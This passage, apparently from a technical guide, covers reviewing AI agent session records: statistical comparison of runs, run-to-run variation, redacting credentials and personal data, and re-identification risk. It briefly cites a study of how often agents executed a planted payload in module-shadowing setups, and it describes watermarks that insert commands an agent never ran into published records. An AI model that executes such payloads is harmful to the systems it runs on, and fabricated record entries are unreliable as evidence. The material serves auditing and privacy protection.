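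A list of changed files is even less informative. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected five attempts at each of 300 programming issues. On the issues that no attempt solved, the overlap in changed files averaged 0.84, where 1 means that two attempts changed exactly the same files. The similarity of the action sequences averaged only 0.50, so the attempts tended to change the same files through different steps. On issues that every attempt solved, the file overlap was 0.92, a difference far too small to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

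The opposite error is to treat a different final state as a wrong one. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* avoids this by comparing an agent's changes, after each edit, with the closest of several known solutions. In one of its examples, 22 of 104 successful runs shared an alternative to the official fix, and all 22 would have looked partly wrong if compared only with that fix.

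### Timelines and comparisons written by a model

Sometimes the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. In *A Time-Based Visualization for Agent-Based Codebase Interactions*, Kawamoto, Higo and Kula describe Agent ATO, which draws each coding session as a row of coloured marks for searching, reading, writing and running code. They ran one agent ten times on each of two real software bugs. The timelines of two runs with similar repairs showed that the agent kept testing its edits in one run and never tested them in the other, which the final code alone wouldn't have revealed.

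The colours come from simple rules about commands, but a command such as `python3` may run a test or overwrite a file. The rules recognise only some of the ways to overwrite a file. Kawamoto and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the timelines help people compare runs faster or more accurately. Reading the timelines by eye is also impractical with hundreds of sessions.

A language model can read many more sessions and can, in principle, distinguish a harmless rewording from a change of plan. Li and colleagues tested this on issues where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. For each issue, they chose the most similar successful and failed attempts. They asked a model to find the earliest lasting difference that mattered to the outcome, ignoring wording, equivalent reads and harmless changes of order. A second model did the same without seeing the first model's answers.

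In 43 cases, both models found such a difference, and in 20 of those they chose the same pair of steps. They agreed more closely than that count suggests, because within each session the median distance between their choices was zero steps. Still, reviewers relying on different models would often start reading at different places. Both models could also choose the same wrong step, so their agreement doesn't prove they are accurate.

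The models did worse when they had to judge the choices. Li and colleagues hid the outcomes and asked whether both attempts' next actions were reasonable, then asked again with the attempts in the opposite order. The first model's answer changed in 16 of 40 cases. The two models agreed on about 60% of cases, but because the answers were only yes or no, much of that agreement could be due to chance.

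A reviewer can still use a model to narrow down a long comparison, provided the model gives the event numbers for every difference it reports. The reviewer should run the model with the sessions in both orders and check the cited events in the records. Missed differences are harder to catch, so the reviewer should also use fixed rules to check every payment, deletion and message. Even if a difference passes these checks, two runs can't show whether it is more than chance.

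## Telling a real change from run-to-run variation

Suppose that after the $8,841 payment the shop adds a line to the system prompt telling the agent to take the refund amount from the price field. A single re-execution then refunds $42.00, but the old prompt might have done the same on a second try. If the old agent gets this request right 65% of the time, then in 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 45.5% of pairs of runs, one run will be right and the other wrong, even though the agent is unchanged.

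Running each version many times shows how much the agent's behavior varies when the version stays the same. Differences between versions can then be judged against that variation.

### Comparing success rates

The shop re-executes the session 20 times with each prompt in a simulated shop. The agent pays the right amount in 13 runs with the old prompt and 18 with the new one.

Fisher's exact test estimates how often a gap at least this large would arise if the prompt made no difference. If the same 31 successes and 9 failures were split at random into two groups of 20, one group or the other would get two or fewer of the failures about 13% of the time. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.13, and most researchers want a value below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

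This doesn't mean the new prompt is useless. If it really raised the success rate from 65% to 90%, an experiment with 20 runs of each version would reach p < 0.05 only about 36% of the time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give a standard formula for the number of runs each version needs:

n ≈ 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the gap to detect and σ² is the variance of a single result. The two z values are 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. A yes-or-no result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), and averaging this over the two versions gives the following figures.

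| Old success rate | New success rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | About 40 |
| 65% | 80% | About 140 |
| 65% | 70% | About 1,400 |

Fisher's test is conservative, so it needs more runs than the formula gives. The shop should plan for about 50 runs of each prompt and choose the number in advance. If it keeps adding runs until p drops below 0.05, it will get a false alarm much more than 5% of the time.

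If the shop tests the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Friday, an unannounced change to the hosted model could look like an effect of the prompt. A useful check from *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) is to measure the same condition again in a separate batch and see how far the two batches differ. Alternating the two prompts throughout the day would also help.

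All of these runs start from one customer's message, so the shop has to test other messages to find out whether the prompt improves refunds in general. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of an average score as σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT), where n is the number of tasks, T is the number of runs per task, σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of one task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs per task shrinks only the second. In the paper's example with 400 runs, 100 tasks with four runs each gave a 68% lower standard error than ten tasks with 40 runs each. Spreading runs over many tasks therefore suits the shop, but a reviewer who wants to know how often the agent mishandles order 8841 has only one task and needs to use every run on it.

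### Particular actions and whole sessions

If a reviewer is less interested in success than in one action, such as opening another customer's order, the same test works on the number of sessions that contain the action. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) uses a permutation test to compare how often agents executed a payload under different conditions. The test shuffles the condition labels 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled labels give a difference as large as the real one. Shuffling only among runs of the same model prevents differences between models from affecting the result.

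The reviewer should choose which action to test before looking at the data. Testing 20 unrelated actions at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The same study adjusts its p-values for the number of behaviours tested.

A permutation test can also compare whole sessions, given a way to measure the distance between two sessions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses two such measures. The first compares how often each kind of action occurs, ignoring order. The second is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence.

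Suppose the shop runs each prompt four times and applies the second measure to the tool calls. With the old prompt, the agent checks the refund policy before paying in one of the four runs. With the new prompt, it does so in three. A run with the check and a run without it are 1/3 apart, because they differ by one insertion and the longer one has three tool calls.

1. The average distance between runs of the same version is 0.167.
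2. The average distance between runs of different versions is 0.208, which is 0.042 higher before rounding.
3. If the prompt made no difference, the labels "old" and "new" would be arbitrary. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight runs "old".
4. In 34 of those 70, the gap is at least as large as the real one, so p is about 0.49.

The agent seemed to go from rarely checking the policy to usually checking it, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. With three runs of each version, this test could never give a p-value below 0.1, however different the sessions were, because there are only 20 ways to label the six runs and swapping the two version labels always gives the same distances.

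With 20 runs of each version, there are about 138 billion ways to assign the version labels, so researchers try a few thousand at random. The measure of distance must not depend on the runs under test. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) describes a test whose measure did depend on them, and it raised false alarms in 5% to 10% of cases instead of the intended 5%. Building the measure from half the responses and testing on the other half brought the rate back to about 5%.

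### How much unchanged agents vary

Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 programming issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, which produced 60,000 sessions. An agent's best and worst scores across the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Scores still varied when the temperature was set to 0.

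The standard deviation of these scores was typically about 1.5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, two single runs of the same agent will differ by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. Companies have announced new models based on smaller gains. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend nine runs of the benchmark for each agent, or 4,500 sessions, to detect a 2-point improvement, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs.

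Most pairs of runs diverged early, with the median first difference in the first 1% of the session's tokens. For one model, it came at token 5 at the normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole folder and succeeded.

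Agents vary from run to run in their actions as well as their scores. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 research questions. Ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. Rankings based on single runs put the models in the wrong order 29.3% of the time.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured variation in tool choice and in tool arguments separately. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, with simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical across runs, the order of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. The final messages were identical less than 5% of the time.

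In 60% of the pairs that diverged, the first difference came in the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests monitoring only those steps, but even the hard tasks averaged three tool calls, so there were few later steps where runs could diverge. Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it didn't predict failure. That may be true of a reworded search query, but it wouldn't be true of a changed refund amount, and averaging over all arguments hides the difference.

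More recent models show the same pattern. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented banking cases. The paper calls these runs replays, but they used live models. Each case's agreement score is the share of runs that gave the most common result.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
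| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs the score can't fall below 33%, so the figures in the last row are low. Some of the variation was only in wording, but some was in the evidence the model found. In one case Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in all three runs and always escalated the problem to a human. In two runs it found a record of 50 similar cases, and in the other it searched for a slightly different phrase and found nothing. A reviewer who read only the decision would not know that one run lacked this evidence.

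### Agreement, evidence and correctness

Khatchadourian's earlier *Replayable Financial Agents* defines agreement differently, and its definition suits incident reviews better. It takes one run as the reference and measures the share of all runs that match it. There are three versions of the measure:

- Decision determinism requires the same final decision.
- Action determinism requires the same sequence of tools.
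- Signature determinism requires the same sequence of tools with the same arguments.

Suppose the recorded session refunded $8,841 and nine re-executions each refund $42.00. Nine of the ten runs agree, so a score based on the most common result would be 90%. A score based on agreement with the recorded session would be 10%, because that session matches only itself. From the second score, the reviewer can see that none of the re-executions repeated the incident.

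An agent can also be consistently wrong. In Mehta's tests, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors came on questions where it took almost the same path every time. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore proposes a second measure, faithfulness, the share of claims in the agent's explanation that the retrieved evidence supports. If the agent justified a refund with the price, the order number and a delivery date, and the lookup had returned only the first two, its faithfulness would be 2/3. Under the proposed check, a claim must share enough words with a piece of evidence, and match it on names and numbers, to count as supported.

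The evidence for this second measure is weak. The January 2026 edition reported a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and faithfulness. A later edition, based on 2,957 runs, dropped that result along with a rule for choosing sample sizes. It also explains that the "faithfulness score" in the original logs recorded only whether the decision matched a label written in advance. The definition may still be useful, but the correlation is not reliable enough to cite.

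Agreement also can't reveal a faulty recorder. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs that had agreed perfectly. The damaged records still agreed perfectly, because the same call was missing from all of them.

### Switching the randomness off

Forcing the agent to give the same output every time would make the shop's comparisons easier, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against doing this by default. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, shows only one of the many outputs a model could produce. The paper claims that testing this way underestimates both what a model can do and how often it does something dangerous, because rare outputs appear only when the model is sampled many times.

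Suppose the refund agent requests $42.00 with probability 98% and $8,841 with probability 2%. Greedy decoding would normally return $42.00 in every test, while 200 sampled runs would have a 98% chance of including at least one request for $8,841. If the shop uses sampling when it serves customers, greedy tests would normally miss an error that occurs in 2% of live runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues' results give partial support. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the issues at its normal temperature but 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2, scored almost the same at both settings, so the effect depends on the model.

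The counterargument is that fixed outputs are still the best way to isolate a fault. A cut-point replay, for example, can test rewritten code with a single run because the model's responses stay the same. Joshi and colleagues accept much of this, calling bit-for-bit repeatability "extremely valuable" for debugging, regression testing and some audits. For ordinary use, though, they prefer to aim for distributional reproducibility, where individual outputs vary but the frequency of each kind stays the same.

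The paper's argument is strongest against greedy decoding, so the two goals conflict less than the title suggests. Sampling on a batch-invariant server, with a different recorded seed for each run, meets both goals.

Using the same seed doesn't make one run of each prompt enough to compare them, because each run is still only one sample. Any change to the prompt changes the model's scores for possible next tokens, so the same random draws can lead to quite different text.

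### What one recorded incident can support

If the record of the $8,841 refund is genuine, it shows that the agent requested that amount and the harness sent it, so the shop's safeguards failed at least once. A reviewer with only this record can infer almost nothing about how often the agent makes the mistake, since the session came to their attention only because something went wrong.

For the same reason, the reviewer shouldn't count the original session when estimating the failure rate. If 20 re-executions all go well, adding the original would give one failure in 21, or nearly 5%. The 20 new runs alone give an estimate of zero, with an upper limit of about 14% at 95% confidence. After 200 runs without a failure, the limit would be about 1.5%, or up to 15 wrong refunds per 1,000 similar requests.

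The reviewer needs about 300 re-executions to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that happens once in 100 runs. These runs estimate the mistake rate only for this customer's message. The rate among all the shop's customers depends on how often similar messages arrive, so the reviewer would also need a random sample of the shop's other sessions.

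## Finding and replacing sensitive content

A random sample of the shop's sessions would help a reviewer estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. It would also contain the names and email addresses of hundreds of customers, and any API tokens the lookup tool returned. Before the shop hands over the sample, it has to find this material and decide what to replace it with.

### What to protect, and from whom

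| Category | Example | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The API token in event 2 | Anyone who gets a copy |
| Personal data | The customer's name, email address and phone number | Fraudsters, or someone who knows the customer |
| Other parties' confidential material | A supplier's wholesale price, stored with the order | The supplier's competitors |
| Infrastructure details | The internal hostname | Someone planning to break into the shop's network |
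| The developer's intellectual property | The system prompt and the rules for spotting false claims | Competitors, and customers who want to get around the rules |
| Hazardous technical content | A working attack in the record of a hacking test | Anyone able to run it |

How much to remove depends on who will receive the record. No recipient needs a working token. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement may need the rules on false claims to judge whether the agent followed them, but readers of a public incident report don't.

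Some categories of sensitive content are much easier to recognise than others. Many tokens have a fixed format, but a supplier's wholesale price looks like any other price, and only someone who knows the business can tell that it is confidential.

### One email address in ten places

Suppose the customer, Dana, gives the address dana@example.com in her first message. If the record stores the full history with every model call, the address appears ten times across the five events. It is in the request and response of event 1 and in the arguments and result of event 2. The requests of events 3 and 5 each repeat three of those four copies.

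A search for the address would find all ten. A longer session could also refer to Dana in ways that the search would miss.

| Where | What the record might contain | Found by searching for the address? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result or later prompt | `dana@example.com` | Yes |
| Chain of thought | "Dana says the parcel was crushed" | No |
| File path | `/receipts/dana_8841.pdf` | No |
| Web address | `?email=dana%40example.com` | No |
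| Encoded message header | `ZGFuYUBleGFtcGxlLmNvbQ==` | No |

The last row is the same address in Base64, which programs often use to write data with only plain characters. Anyone can decode it within seconds.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, measured how often redacted recordings still identify a customer. They recorded 240 runs of simulated data-processing workflows, each about one invented customer from a list of 32. The workflows also wrote the customer's details into notifications in several disguised forms, including Base64 and email addresses with "at" and "dot" spelled out. After redaction with a fixed set of patterns, a basic matching program identified the right customer in 49 runs. A more thorough program, which also handled odd spellings and fragments of identifiers, did so in 225. Presidio, a widely used open-source redaction tool, left the customer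 identifiable in 202 runs with its default settings.

The thorough program identified the customer in only 65 of the unredacted records. Those records also exposed other customers, so several customers often tied for the best match. Redaction had removed some of the competing names, which made the right one easier to identify.

### How detectors find sensitive text

The simplest detectors look for patterns. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction*, the guide to a product for monitoring agents, lists patterns for tokens from services such as GitHub, Amazon and Stripe. Many of these tokens start with a recognisable prefix. The guide also lists looser patterns for settings such as `PASSWORD=`. The software applies these to tool calls, tool results and system prompts but not to the model's own prose, where they would raise too many false alarms. If the shop's API token has its own format, the shop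 may have to write a pattern for it.

A checksum can reduce false alarms. The last digit of a payment card number is chosen so that a weighted sum of all the digits is divisible by 10. About nine in ten random numbers of the same length fail this test, so a detector can ignore them.

Entropy tests look for strings that seem random, as many tokens do. The entropy of a string is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

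where pᵢ is the share of its characters that are character i. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, and 32 random hexadecimal digits usually score about 3.6. A threshold of 3.4 would separate the two, but it would miss the password "sunshine2026", which scores 3.1. It would also flag many of the harmless random IDs that harnesses attach to tool calls.

Names have no fixed format, so detectors often use a named-entity model, a small neural network that labels words as names of people, places or organisations. Presidio combines such a model with pattern matching. A general-purpose language model can also use context to identify sensitive strings, but running it over a whole record is expensive. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the cost by giving the model only 200 characters of code around each candidate secret. The shop should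 also consider where the model runs, since using a hosted one means sending the unredacted record to another company.

These methods fail in different ways. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested one detector of each kind on messy, informal text. The rule-based tool failed on unusual formats, the named-entity model failed on unfamiliar wording, and the language model confused types of data and gave unstable output. Using several detectors together therefore makes sense, though each one adds its own false alarms.

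Human reviewers can spot sensitive content that none of these tools has a category for, such as the name of an unannounced product. They will do this better if the shop shows them each distinct passage once instead of 24 copies of the same history.

### How often detectors are wrong

Recall is the share of sensitive items that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are sensitive. If a record has 400 sensitive items and a detector flags 500, of which 396 are correct, its recall is 99% and its precision is about 79%. The 4 items it missed would leak, and redacting the 104 it flagged wrongly would remove evidence.

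de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, give unusually detailed figures for a detector that is small enough to run on a laptop. It labels every token in a text as either harmless or one of eight types of sensitive data.

| Test material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Invented personal data in six languages | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Credentials in program code | 75.0% | 96.5% |
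| Invented legal and medical questions | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| The same questions, after further training on a tenth of that dataset's training examples | 96.3% | 96.0% |

The researchers had partly corrected the test labels used in the first two rows. Precision is low in the third row partly because that dataset labels only the question's author as private, while the detector also flags other people. Still, the jump in the fourth row suggests that the shop should test and tune a detector on its own sessions before trusting a published score.

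Context also makes a large difference. The detector found 91.9% of phone numbers that followed a short phrase such as "my home landline number", but only 31.8% of those without any clue. For credentials, the figures were 70.8% and 36.1%. A lookup result that names each field gives the detector a clue, but a shell command may print only the value.

Results for Presidio vary even more. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that Presidio caught every email address in two datasets with no false alarms, but masked many harmless words as names. In *REDACT* (2026), a test covering 25 languages, Presidio found only 23% of complete mentions of personal information and 2% of partial ones. Its recall for the most sensitive types was 7%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results probably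 differ because email addresses have a regular format and much of the *REDACT* material doesn't.

Redaction tools can miss disguised text, but cleaning up the text before searching it partly fixes this. In *PerceptFence* (2026), Presidio found 18.3% of personal numbers whose digits someone had deliberately split up, while a tool that ignored the extra spaces found 82.8%. The paper notes that reassembling split digits is not an advertised feature of Presidio.

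Tests of detectors can also be flawed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew the first recall figure for *NovaFabric* after discovering that the test sessions contained no secret of a type the scanner supported. Three of the rules also flagged strings by length alone, and destroyed three of nine harmless strings in every run. The repaired rules caught all 14 types of planted credential and left all nine harmless strings intact. If the 14 types were a random sample, this result would still be compatible with a true recall of about 78%.

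Recall is harder to measure for human reviewers. De Bourcy and colleagues had people check a language model's decisions about text where a detector and the test labels disagreed. The reviewers agreed with the model on all 100 items they checked that the detector had flagged but the labels had omitted. For labelled items that the detector had not flagged, they agreed on only 85%. Neither figure measures how many secrets a person would find in a long record. The shop could estimate that by planting fake tokens and names in a few sessions and counting how many its reviewers catch.

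### What 99% recall leaves behind

Suppose a long session contains 400 occurrences of sensitive content. A detector with 99% recall misses 400 × 0.01 = 4 of them on average. If misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 400 is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%.

| Recall | Average number missed | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 4 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% |
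| 99.99% | 0.04 | 96% |

Even replacing 99.99% of occurrences isn't enough for a large sample. A hundred such sessions contain 40,000 occurrences, so the shop would again miss four on average and have a 2% chance of missing none.

Misses are rarely independent, because the same values recur in agent records. The 400 occurrences might be 20 values with 20 copies each, and a pattern that catches one copy of a token catches every identical copy. If the detector finds either all the copies of a value or none, the chance of catching everything rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The average number missed is still four, because each missed value leaves 20 copies.

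A detector may catch a sensitive value in one place and miss it in another, so a second pass can help. Once the detector has found dana@example.com anywhere, a simple program can search the whole record for that address and its common encodings. This second pass can't help with values the detector never found.

### Revoking leaked credentials

By the time the shop redacts the refund session, the harness has already sent the shop's API token to the model's provider in events 3 and 5. Logs and backups may also contain copies. Deleting the token from the reviewer's copy doesn't remove the others, so the shop should revoke it, issue a new one, and check whether anyone has used the old one.

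Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the same response on a larger scale. After the July break-in, the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and started replacing others as a precaution. A single missed token can expose a large amount of data. Truffle Security scanned 7.6 petabytes of AI training data and reports that one exposed credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, though it makes software for finding leaked secrets and so has a commercial interest in such findings.

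Revoking every token before sharing the session also makes any missed ones much less dangerous. If the four missed occurrences are all copies of a revoked token, leaving them in the reviewer's copy does little harm. Personal data, such as Dana's name, can't be revoked, so it needs a more careful search.

### What to put in its place

The choice of replacement determines which questions a reviewer can still answer.

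| Method | What the reviewer might see | What the reviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing where the address was | Whether the lookup returned an address at all |
| Typed label | `[EMAIL]` | Whether two addresses were the same |
| Consistent pseudonym | `EMAIL_1` everywhere | Details of the address itself, such as its domain |
| Realistic synthetic value | `morgan@example.net` | Any sign that the value is false, unless the shop marks it |
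| Generalisation | "Under $50" for $42.00 | The exact amount |
| Paraphrase | "The agent confirmed that the claim was valid" | The original wording, and the evidence for the claim |

Suppose the reviewer wants to check that the agent opened the order of the customer who complained. With typed labels, the complaint and the order both show `[EMAIL]`, even if the agent opened a stranger's order. Pseudonyms would reveal that mistake, because the complaint would show `EMAIL_1` and the order would show `EMAIL_2`.

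Xu, Wang and colleagues introduced faults into their workflows, such as returning the wrong customer's records, and gave a program either original or redacted records to diagnose and repair each fault. The output was correct in all 210 faulty runs with the original records, in 140 with pattern-redacted records, and in all 210 with pseudonyms that were consistent within each run. The thorough matching program couldn't identify any of the customers from the pseudonymized records. However, the researchers had designed the pseudonyms to cover the same disguises that the matching program looked for, so a different attack might identify some customers.

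An alternative to pseudonyms is to remove the identities and state the result of comparing them, for example that none of the returned records belonged to the customer in the request. In tests, this worked as well as pseudonyms with the original program, but a separately written program repaired 39 of 42 faults from these statements and all 42 from pseudonyms. Pseudonyms also let an external reviewer make the comparison instead of relying on the shop's result. However, reusing the same pseudonyms across many sessions makes it easier to identify people.

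Typed labels are good enough for some purposes. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method for identifying which of several agents wrote each part of a text. Replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with labels barely affected the method's accuracy in most of the nine arrangements of agents tested, and reduced it slightly in two.

Paraphrasing can hide facts that have no fixed form, but it also tends to remove a lot of harmless detail. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, broke 514 emails and essays into 8,053 separate facts and asked language models to remove those that a given policy treated as secret. Masking individual words removed 36% to 52% of the secret facts, depending on the model, and kept 73% to 85% of the harmless ones. The most thorough rewriting removed 80.9% of the secret facts but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones. At those rates, an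 agent record would still contain about a fifth of its secrets, and a reviewer would probably struggle with it because more than 60% of its harmless facts would be missing. However, a language model did the scoring, and results for agent records may differ from those for emails.

### SlotGuard: hiding values from the model provider

Grafana's product can also replace any sensitive text it finds with the word "redact" before the text reaches the model. If it replaced Dana's address in her first message, the agent might try to look up a customer whose address was "redact". Grafana warns that the original value can't be recovered, and suggests a separate tool for any task that needs it later.

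*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a tool of that kind, which protects text that a harness sends to a model provider. Preparing a record for a reviewer is a different task, but the two have much in common. SlotGuard works in four steps.

1. It scans each prompt and tool result for private values, using rules and, optionally, a small language model on the same machine.
2. It replaces names, addresses and file paths with numbered labels that keep their useful structure. In the paper's example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, so the model can still see that it is a PDF in a legal folder. Credentials become fake values in the same format.
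3. It stores each pair of real and substitute values in a table, and uses that table to catch later fragments and variations of the same value.
4. When the model requests a tool call, SlotGuard checks the labels against the table and puts the real values back just before the tool runs.

The labels stay the same throughout a session because SlotGuard derives an internal identifier for each value from the value, its type and a secret key for that session. A new session has a new key, so the identifiers don't match across sessions.

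Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 invented sessions. Replacing them with simple typed labels left 200 credentials recoverable, all of which had appeared in separate pieces, while SlotGuard left none recoverable. SlotGuard also removed all 20,814 characters that the researchers had marked as sensitive in a set of 9,229 file paths.

They then tested whether models could still do 200 short tasks with the altered text.

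| Model | Original text | Generic redaction | Typed labels | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Generic redaction fails so badly because the model needs a usable file path or command, and a label such as `PATH` isn't one. A reviewer who only reads the session doesn't have to run anything, and so would lose less than these figures indicate. The figures are more relevant to a reviewer who plans to continue the session with a live model.

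The perfect privacy scores warrant some caution because Xia and Park planted the secrets themselves and didn't test whether a determined attacker could work out the hidden values. On a separate set of 30 sensitive file names, the rules alone found only 40%. Adding the small language model raised recall to 100% but lowered precision from 100% to about 83%. The tool also missed one file path in a set of 24 deliberately difficult inputs. Xia and Park call for tests on real company sessions.

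If the shop reused this approach for external review, it would have to tell the reviewer which values were fake. Otherwise, a realistic fake API token in event 2 could lead the reviewer to report a leak that never happened.

### RedAct: hiding know-how

Removing every name and token from a record still leaves the agent's method visible, which may be what the developer most wants to protect. *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) describes a system for publishing records without revealing reusable know-how, such as formulas, thresholds and the order of checks. The system, also written RedAct, is unrelated to the language test of the same name.

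The developer gives RedAct the private instruction files that the agent used. A language model lists the protected items in them, and a person removes duplicates. A second model then rewrites the agent's turns in vaguer terms, keeping the final answers, the order of events and evidence of which tools the agent used. Finally, RedAct can add watermarks, which are small, harmless habits that the developer can later look for in a competitor's model.

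The evaluation used 75 long professional tasks, such as scientific calculations and code review. The researchers measured how much other agents gained from the records with a figure they call normalised skill transfer:

(score with the records − score without help) / (score with the private files − score without help)

Without help, agents passed 68.0% of the checks on average. With the private files they passed 76.5%, and with instructions that a model extracted from the original records they passed 73.5%. The extracted instructions provided about 65% (5.5 / 8.5) of the benefit of the private files. After RedAct rewrote the records, agents passed 67.5%, slightly worse than with no help. Two other ways of reusing the records also stopped being useful.

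When the researchers asked a model for a general rewrite without the list of protected items, one agent still got 51.6% of the benefit through extracted instructions. When the model had the list, the agent did worse than it did with no help.

RedAct kept 91% to 97% of the audit evidence the researchers counted, including final answers, tool names and required output fields, but 29.4% of the protected items also remained. Two people read 50 of the rewritten records and rated their usefulness in an audit at an average of 6.48 out of 10. A score of 5 to 6 meant that a reader could roughly follow the agent but not locate a specific error, and 7 to 8 meant that the main workflow was clear but some details were missing.

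For an external reviewer, the way RedAct rewrites is a bigger problem than the score. It instructs the model to write naturally and not to mark anything as redacted, so the reader can't tell which sentences are original. One type of watermark inserts a command that the agent never ran, along with an invented result. This would make the record unsafe as evidence of what happened, though it may be acceptable in a published demonstration.

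The reviewer may also have to examine the know-how itself. Suppose the agent's reasoning includes "the claim is under $50, so no manager needs to approve it". Rewriting this as "the claim meets the approval rules" would hide the threshold, but it would also replace a statement the reviewer could check with a conclusion they have to accept. To use this approach for an audit, the shop would have to turn off the watermarks, mark every altered passage, and let the auditor see the real thresholds on its premises.

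### Redacting at capture or later

The shop can redact each event before saving it, or save everything and redact a copy when somebody asks for one.

Redacting sensitive data at capture means fewer people and systems ever hold it. Grafana's software does this inside the customer's own application, replacing each detected token with a label, so the token never reaches Grafana's storage.

The drawback is that mistakes are permanent. If a pattern mistakes order number 8841 for part of a phone number and removes it, nobody can later discover that the agent confused that number with the price. Redaction can also miss values. By default, Grafana's secrets scanner doesn't scan users' messages or look for names, postal addresses or phone numbers. Its documentation also contradicts itself about the model's output, including assistant text in the scan in one passage and excluding generated text in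 another. A team that uses the scanner should send a fake token through every part of a session and check what reaches storage.

The model's reasoning is particularly hard to redact before a model call. Grafana's filters skip reasoning blocks because changing them would invalidate the provider's signature, so a secret token that the model copied into its reasoning would not be redacted.

Redacting a copy after the session is recorded avoids permanently damaging the original. The organization can give an auditor more detail than the public, use a better detector next year, and restore a passage if the reviewer shows that it matters. However, it has to keep an original that contains secrets. That file needs encryption, a short list of people who can open it, and a deletion date after the review ends. The organization also needs a way to show that the redacted copy came from that original.

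Combining the two seems best for most organisations. They could remove credentials at capture, using only precise patterns to find them and replacing each token with its own pseudonym, because a reviewer may need to know which token the agent used but hardly ever needs its characters. They could leave everything else in the protected original until they know who is asking and what that person needs to find out.

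## Identifying people and organisations from redacted sessions

A redacted session can still point to one customer after the shop has removed every name, address and token from it. Suppose the redacted refund session says that a parcel delivered on 2 March arrived crushed and that the customer got $42.00 back. The shop has 100,000 customers. If 0.4% of them received a parcel that day, 1% of orders cost exactly $42.00 and 2% of parcels arrive damaged, the expected number of customers who match all three details by chance is

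100,000 × 0.004 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.08

assuming the details are independent. Dana is therefore probably the only match. To name her, a reader also needs a source that connects the details to a person, such as a delivery list or a photo of the crushed parcel that she posted online.

Researchers have known about this problem for decades. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate that zip code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of people in the United States.

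### Clues in agent sessions

Agent sessions contain many details that can identify people or organisations. A coding session may include an unusual error message that also appears in a public bug report, or a comment that describes an unannounced product. A research agent's search queries can reveal what a company plans to buy. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) warns that records of developers' work with agents may contain identifying or proprietary information even when the code itself is public.

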